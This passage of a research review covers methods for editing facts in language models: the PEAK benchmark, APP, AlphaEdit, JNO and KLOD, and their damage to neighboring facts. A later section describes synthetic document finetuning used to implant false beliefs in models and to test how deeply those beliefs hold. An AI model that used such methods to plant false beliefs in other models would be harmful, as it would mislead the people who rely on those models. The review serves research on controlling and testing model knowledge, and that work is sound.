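The first term penalizes every pair in which the right answer's log probability does not exceed the wrong answer's by a margin $\mu$, which Ma and colleagues set to 2. If the logarithms are natural, the right answer has to be about 7.4 times as probable as the wrong one. The second term penalizes any right answer that loses probability, and the third penalizes any wrong answer that gains it.

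In the first worked case above, the probability of right answer C fell from 0.08 to 0.005, and that of wrong answer X fell from 0.05 to 0.03. Before averaging, this pair adds 2 + ln(0.03/0.005), or about 3.8, to $\mathcal{L}_1$. C adds ln(0.08/0.005), or about 2.8, to $\mathcal{L}_2$, and X adds nothing to $\mathcal{L}_3$. $\mathcal{L}_1$ would have penalized this pair even before the edit, when C was only 1.6 times as probable as X. APP can therefore push right and wrong answers further apart than they were in the original model.

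The editor minimizes its usual loss plus a weighted sum of these terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_e + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_1 + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_2 + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_3$$

For ROME on LLaMA-2 7B, APP's three terms are weighted 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. APP changes only the search for $v_*$, which is where a repair has to act according to the shared-key argument, and leaves ROME's formula for updating the model's weights unchanged. MEND uses only the first term, and KN can't use APP because it has no training loss.

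The terms conflict with the editor's objective, and their weights determine the balance between the two. If the old answers start with a combined probability of 0.40, the second term reaches zero only if the new answer's probability stays at or below 0.60, while minimizing ROME's loss pushes that probability toward one.

| LLaMA-2 7B, PEAK-CF | Efficacy | AFF, Hard | ANF, Hard | AFF, Random | ANF, Random |
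|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.69 | 93.05 | 82.47 | 83.80 | 52.25 |
| ROME with APP | 100.00 | 43.11 | 20.14 | 36.86 | 13.74 |
| MEMIT | 99.95 | 94.26 | 84.14 | 86.03 | 53.61 |
| MEMIT with APP | 99.42 | 38.83 | 17.41 | 32.65 | 11.69 |
| FT | 98.27 | 74.51 | 60.62 | 64.22 | 38.72 |
| FT with APP | 98.01 | 68.44 | 49.62 | 57.93 | 33.34 |

ROME and MEMIT improve a great deal, and FT only a little. The accompanying losses look small, partly because the efficacy test is so easy to pass. ROME's score on reworded prompts drops from 97.74 to 94.24. The losses are clearer on the 13-billion-parameter model, where efficacy falls from 100.00 to 96.59 and the score on reworded prompts falls from 97.90 to 91.41.

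On PEAK-T, APP cuts ROME's AFF on GPT-J from 60.48 to 31.56 but makes MEND's slightly worse. For MEND with APP on GPT-2 XL, the paper reports the same four additivity scores for both datasets (26.27, 28.81, 12.21 and 11.07). This is probably a copying error, so the scores aren't safe to use for either dataset.

Ma and colleagues then removed the terms one at a time from the LLaMA-2 edits. Each removal made additivity worse, and removing the margin term did the most harm. This fits the comparison in which ROME received all the right answers, which showed that APP mostly adds control over the wrong answers. The right answers alone brought ROME's AFF to 50.27, not far from APP's 43.11, but left its ANF at 64.91, compared with APP's 20.14.

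That control is also the part of the result that needs the most caution. APP trains on the same wrong answers that the Hard scores test. The edit doesn't use the Random wrong answers, yet APP still lowers ROME's ANF on them from 52.25 to 13.74, so it does more than suppress the wrong answers it trained on. But training and testing use the same right answers, and ANF depends on the least probable of them, so APP also improves the Random score by keeping those right answers probable.

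A cleaner test would protect some of a subject's right answers and score only the others. Ma and colleagues came close when they gave APP only one, three or five right and wrong answers for each edit. Even a few answers clearly improved the results, and more helped further. If the scores still covered the full lists, as the description suggests, some of the protection spreads to answers they hadn't given APP.

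For every edit, a developer using APP needs a list of the right answers the model already knows and a list of plausible wrong ones. A knowledge base can supply both lists for the host countries of the Olympics, but it is less reliable for an obscure author's books. If a right answer is missing from the knowledge base, it could end up on the list of wrong ones, and APP would then suppress it.

Two other methods use the model itself as a guide and need no lists. Zhang and colleagues trained the edited model to behave as the original model does when its prompt contains the new fact. In GPT-J, this cut the target's probability on other questions about the subject from 54.15% to 10.18%, but the right answer's probability rose only from 1.80% to 3.52%, about half its level before the edit.

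Liu and colleagues replaced the usual goal of 100% probability for the new answer with a mixture that keeps part of the model's own predictions, which would normally include the old answers. But their method takes those predictions from the model as it changes during the edit, and it returns to the 100% goal whenever the mixture would not rank the new answer first, so old answers lost in the early steps might not come back. Neither group tested its method on PEAK, so it is unknown how well either method would preserve a list of answers.

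## What the result means for controlling what a model knows

Ma and colleagues describe the damage to neighboring facts as severe. They say APP repairs part of it, but that the repaired scores are still well below satisfactory. They want other researchers to work on the problem and did not call for developers to abandon editing. They also plan to widen their definition of a neighboring fact.

PEAK supports the claim that editing a model's weights to change one fact also changes others, though only for lists of answers and only in models released by 2023. A skeptic could go further and argue that editing can't control what a model knows, because control requires changing one fact and nothing else, and nobody can prevent the other changes without unacceptable tradeoffs. Those two premises need evidence from elsewhere.

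### A good edit changes more than one fact

Requiring an edit to change nothing else is too strict, because some facts depend on the edited one, as in the Prince example. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study an edit's wanted and unwanted effects together, since a single weight update produces both.

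A fairer standard is that an edit should change the fact and whatever follows from it without making the model's other correct answers wrong. How far an edit can acceptably fall short of this depends on its purpose. A developer updating a product list gains little if the model then gets other products wrong, but one overwriting instructions for making a pathogen might accept the loss of some harmless biology knowledge.

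### Newer editors still disturb other facts

To measure both effects, Huang and colleagues applied edits from RippleEdits to GPT-J one at a time, using five editors. These included PMET, a close relative of MEMIT, and GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to extend an edit to related facts.

| Editor | Facts that should have changed and did (%) | Facts that should have stayed but changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
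| ROME | 60.47 | 65.92 |
| MEMIT | 58.17 | 65.85 |
| PMET | 58.93 | 66.28 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.83 | 71.19 |
| GLAME | 68.23 | 54.46 |
| Average | 62.53 | 64.74 |

On average, an edit broke about 65% of the facts it should have left alone. The true share may be higher, because only facts that GPT-J got right before the edit can count as broken, but the formula divides by all the facts in the group.

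AlphaEdit's 71% is surprising, because its designers built it to protect existing knowledge. It gathers the keys of facts to preserve into a matrix $K_0$ and computes a projector $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$. It then passes the weight update $\Delta$ through this projector, so that

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The layer's output for every key in $K_0$ therefore stays exactly the same. The directions still open to the update form a null space, which gives null-space projection its name.

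The guarantee covers only the keys in $K_0$ and their combinations. The edit changes the output for its own key $k_*$ by $\Delta P k_*$, so it depends only on the part of $k_*$ that the projection keeps. Because questions about the same subject have nearly the same key, their output changes by almost as much. Adding their keys to $K_0$ would protect them but also remove most of the edit.

AlphaEdit also made more of the wanted changes than ROME, which suggests that its edits spread further, both to facts that should change and to facts that shouldn't. But GLAME made the most wanted changes and the fewest unwanted ones, so the two don't have to increase together.

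Huang and colleagues used a wider neighborhood than PEAK's. They drew the facts to preserve from relations other than the edited one, so their figures are weak evidence about damage to the other answers on a list. They built the neighborhoods themselves, partly with automatically generated rules, but in their audit of 200 RippleEdits requests, 96.8% of the facts marked for preservation were marked correctly. Labeling mistakes can therefore explain only a small part of the damage.

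### Is some damage unavoidable?

Ren and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect side effects from any edit to a model's weights. Across many texts, the vectors that a layer produces vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. If $\sigma_k$ is the singular value for direction $k$ and $n$ is the number of sampled vectors, the typical size of a vector along that direction is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. An edit that shifts a vector by $c_k$ along the direction produces a relative change of

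$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

A small $\sigma_k$ makes $R_k$ large. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is 504.9 and the smallest is 0.00012. Relative to normal variation, the same shift is therefore about four million times larger along the weakest direction than along the strongest. Ren and colleagues argue that such distortions pass through later layers and damage unrelated knowledge and reasoning.

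The formula is sound, but it doesn't establish that every edit causes harm. It assumes that edits are small enough for a linear approximation and that the directions stay roughly fixed, which Ren and colleagues call an idealization. They do not assume that the weak directions carry meaning or that edits concentrate there. A shift could be very large for a nearly unused direction and still be too small to change an answer.

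They call this unevenness "dimensional collapse", which is also a strong term for what they measured in the middle of the network. From layer 5 to layer 25, the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the vectors really use, is between 75% and 80% of the maximum. It falls to 25% only in layer 31. The theory explains how a local edit could do widespread damage, and weight editors consistently harmed core abilities in their experiments, but neither the theory nor the experiments rule out a less harmful one.

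*When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a more concrete limit in knowledge-graph embedding models, which are not language models. These models store a vector for each entity and relation and use a formula to score and rank the possible answers to a query. If an edit promotes "chemist" among Marie Curie's occupations, "physicist" can fall from tenth place to eleventh and drop out of a top-ten list, even though its score hasn't changed.

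The simplest edit always brought its target into the top ten. But in samples of 300 edits to each of two models, it pushed out another right answer to the same query 243 times in one model and 238 times in the other. A check limited to facts that used the edited vector showed no damage. PEAK shows the same pattern in language models.

Lai and colleagues then adapted AlphaEdit's null-space idea to prevent the edit from changing the promoted answer's score in other queries that used the same relation. This caused no measured damage, but only 1.3% to 1.4% of the edits worked. The vectors had 256 dimensions, and each independent constraint removed one. For 15 of the 16 relations with at least 1,000 protected facts, the constraints left no direction in which the edit could move. A looser version cut the average number of displaced answers from about 14 to 1.2, and 32.8% to 34.7% of its edits succeeded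 without displacing any.

These percentages don't apply to language models. A top-ten list has a fixed number of places, so promoting one answer must remove another, whereas a language model can divide probability among any number of answers. Its keys also have thousands of dimensions. The trade-off probably does apply, because protecting more keys leaves any linear update less room to make the edit.

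### Two attempts at repair

Huang and colleagues propose Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), which plans the new values for an edit and its consequences together. It penalizes changes more heavily when a key resembles the key of a fact that should stay the same, and it rejects an edit if the planned values don't produce the intended answers.

On LLaMA-3 8B, JNO scored 72.4 and 63.8 on the two RippleEdits measures of preservation, compared with 58.7 and 49.7 for the best competing method. Its edit success was 96.2%, compared with 99.2% for AlphaEdit, partly because JNO refused 3.7% of the requests. With refusals switched off, edit success rose to 98.9% and the preservation scores fell to 66.5 and 57.2, still higher than those of the competing methods. The drop in edit success is modest for a real improvement in preservation, but plenty of damage remains.

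*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) changes the training objective, which is closer to what PEAK's results suggest is needed. The method fine-tunes one weight matrix. It stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches a threshold, normally 0.85, and penalizes any change in the probabilities of all other tokens relative to one another.

After 3,000 CounterFact edits with KLOD, Llama-3 8B kept its original prediction on 44.75% of unrelated prompts. The figure was 15.80% with AlphaEdit and 1.83% with OVERTONE, Liu and colleagues' method that mixes in the model's own predictions. KLOD's edits carried over to reworded prompts less often than OVERTONE's, at 47.37% against 58.12%. On Qwen2.5-7B, KLOD did better than OVERTONE on both measures, but the model kept its original prediction on only 29.45% of unrelated prompts. Jeong and colleagues therefore say that KLOD reduces the damage without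 eliminating it.

Another of their measurements is more informative about neighboring facts. On the edited prompts, they removed the new answer and compared the distribution over the remaining tokens with the original. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.147 for KLOD, against 5.596 for AlphaEdit and 8.680 for OVERTONE. With KLOD, the other possible answers therefore kept almost the same relative probabilities, even after thousands of edits.

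If KLOD did this perfectly for a list of one-token answers and raised a previously improbable new answer to a probability of 0.85, every old answer would keep about 15% of its probability. This matches the second worked case above, where ANF was 0 and AFF was 0.85. A lower threshold would preserve more of the old answers' probability, but Jeong and colleagues found that choosing the threshold involves a tradeoff between success on reworded prompts and locality. They did not run KLOD on PEAK, so these effects are predictions.

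The claim that nobody can remove the damage without unacceptable trade-offs is therefore unproven. Changes in the order of the other answers look largely preventable, and crowding out depends on how probable the editor makes the new answer. Long runs of edits are a harder problem, since even KLOD lost more than half of the unrelated predictions on CounterFact.

### Training on documents instead

Even a severe flaw in weight editors would matter less if another method could replace them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit, and synthetic document finetuning (SDF) as ways to implant a false fact in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than any in PEAK. For SDF, a language model writes 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true. The developer then trains the target model on these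 documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents with Claude Haiku 3.5 cost about $80 per fact, far more than a ROME edit.

The study used 24 false facts, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues tested what they call belief depth in three ways. One of their examples, the claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), illustrates these tests.

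- **Generality** asks whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. They had the model write code for a smart oven, for instance, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness** asks whether the belief survives a challenge. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns.
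- **Internal representation** asks whether the model's vectors for the implanted claim look like those for true statements. They checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers that they had trained to separate true statements from false ones.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one part of a story without making the rest consistent with it. Prompting did well on generality, but the implanted beliefs often did not hold up when challenged. SDF did well on all three tests for most facts, and letting a reasoning model (Qwen3-32B) reason for longer did not reliably undo the beliefs SDF had implanted.

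The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method changes the object of a simple triple, while Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant whole narratives. They had to break each narrative into single-sentence edits. Short sentences lost the context that connected them, and longer ones made the subject's key less distinct. Generating more rewrites of each claim didn't help. The result shows that AlphaEdit is a poor tool for implanting complex beliefs, which is a different problem from the one PEAK measures. It is still evidence against using editors to control what a model knows, because much of what a developer might want to change won't fit into a triple.

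SDF also has limits. A model trained to believe in inverse cube gravity used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained to find implanted falsehoods caught most of them, missing only the most plausible. Slocum and colleagues caution that a model may represent a claim differently without disbelieving it.

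Implanted facts also turned up where they didn't belong. One model, trained on a false account of how the ALS drug Relyvrio was approved, mentioned the drug when asked how regulators assess treatments for rare neurological diseases. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing web pages into the training data and starting each document with a special tag, which trains the model to mention the subject mainly when the tag is present. The final models still mentioned the implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did.

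Højmark and Scheurer (2026), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, ran into the opposite problem. In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, they found that models could recall an implanted fact when asked but often ignored it while working on a task. To make the fact more prominent, they dropped the tag and sometimes the web pages, both of which Slocum and colleagues had used to stop implanted facts from spreading. Training also made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trail off into gibberish in 2% to 10% of responses, and some of their models did worse on general benchmarks.

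A newer variant avoids a separate training run for each fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a tag, so that the model would believe any new fact placed in the tag. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the share of answers that followed the tagged fact rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

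This belief was weaker than one produced by ordinary SDF when a user pushed back, and most of the tests used a small model, Qwen3-8B. But Sutradhar and Roger found that ordinary SDF damaged a model's ability to tell real entities from invented ones, while their version preserved most of that ability. They present the method as a research tool for testing models and do not propose it for models in public use.

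None of these SDF studies tested whether the model kept the old answers on a list, so they don't show that SDF would spare neighboring facts. A possible advantage of SDF is that the documents can state what should remain true. For example, a developer could generate articles in which Apple launches the iPhone 15 and continues to sell the MacBook Air.

Another form of fine-tuning does spread errors, which is a reason for caution. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) updated facts in four recent models with 2 to 31 billion weights. They trained on question-and-answer pairs using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and they included unrelated questions to limit the damage. They then tested facts up to five links away in a graph of 432,562 facts.

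In about 139,000 checks on facts the models had previously answered correctly, roughly 36% of the answers became wrong. Similar names explained few of these errors. Facts about popular entities (those that many other facts point to) were especially vulnerable. Rehearsing a small set of these facts during training reduced the forgetting.

Zhang and colleagues did not test neighboring facts in PEAK's sense, because they excluded relations with several right answers. They did not test SDF either, although they used LoRA, as Slocum and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues' result is still evidence against the idea that only ROME and similar methods cause collateral damage, and that a developer can avoid it by going back to ordinary training.

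### What PEAK leaves untested

PEAK covers only additions. Additivity can't score the removal of private or dangerous information, because a successful deletion lowers the probability of a right answer and would count as forgetting. A test of deletion would also have to check whether someone could still extract the fact by other means. Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply a model held a new belief after SDF, so they did not test this.

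Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they left out methods that don't change the model's weights. One such method is retrieval, in which a system looks up relevant information and gives it to the model along with the question. Ren and colleagues found that a simple version of retrieval outperformed every weight editor in all the conditions they tested. Retrieval is an obvious solution for a list of products, because the system can supply the whole current list. It is much less useful to a developer who wants to remove knowledge from a model, because the old information stays in the weights.

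Every fact in PEAK is also a triple. Ma and colleagues name commonsense, logical and spatial knowledge as areas for later work, but it may be unclear which facts would count as neighbors in those areas. PEAK also doesn't include methods of control that change a model's values or general behavior.

The largest model in PEAK has 13 billion weights and dates from 2023. Later results on the effect of model size are mixed. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF beliefs were at least as strong in larger models, up to 72 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues found that errors far from an update persisted more in their larger models and least in the smallest. No one has published PEAK scores for today's leading models. Where a model's weights are private, only the company that owns it could run the editors on it.
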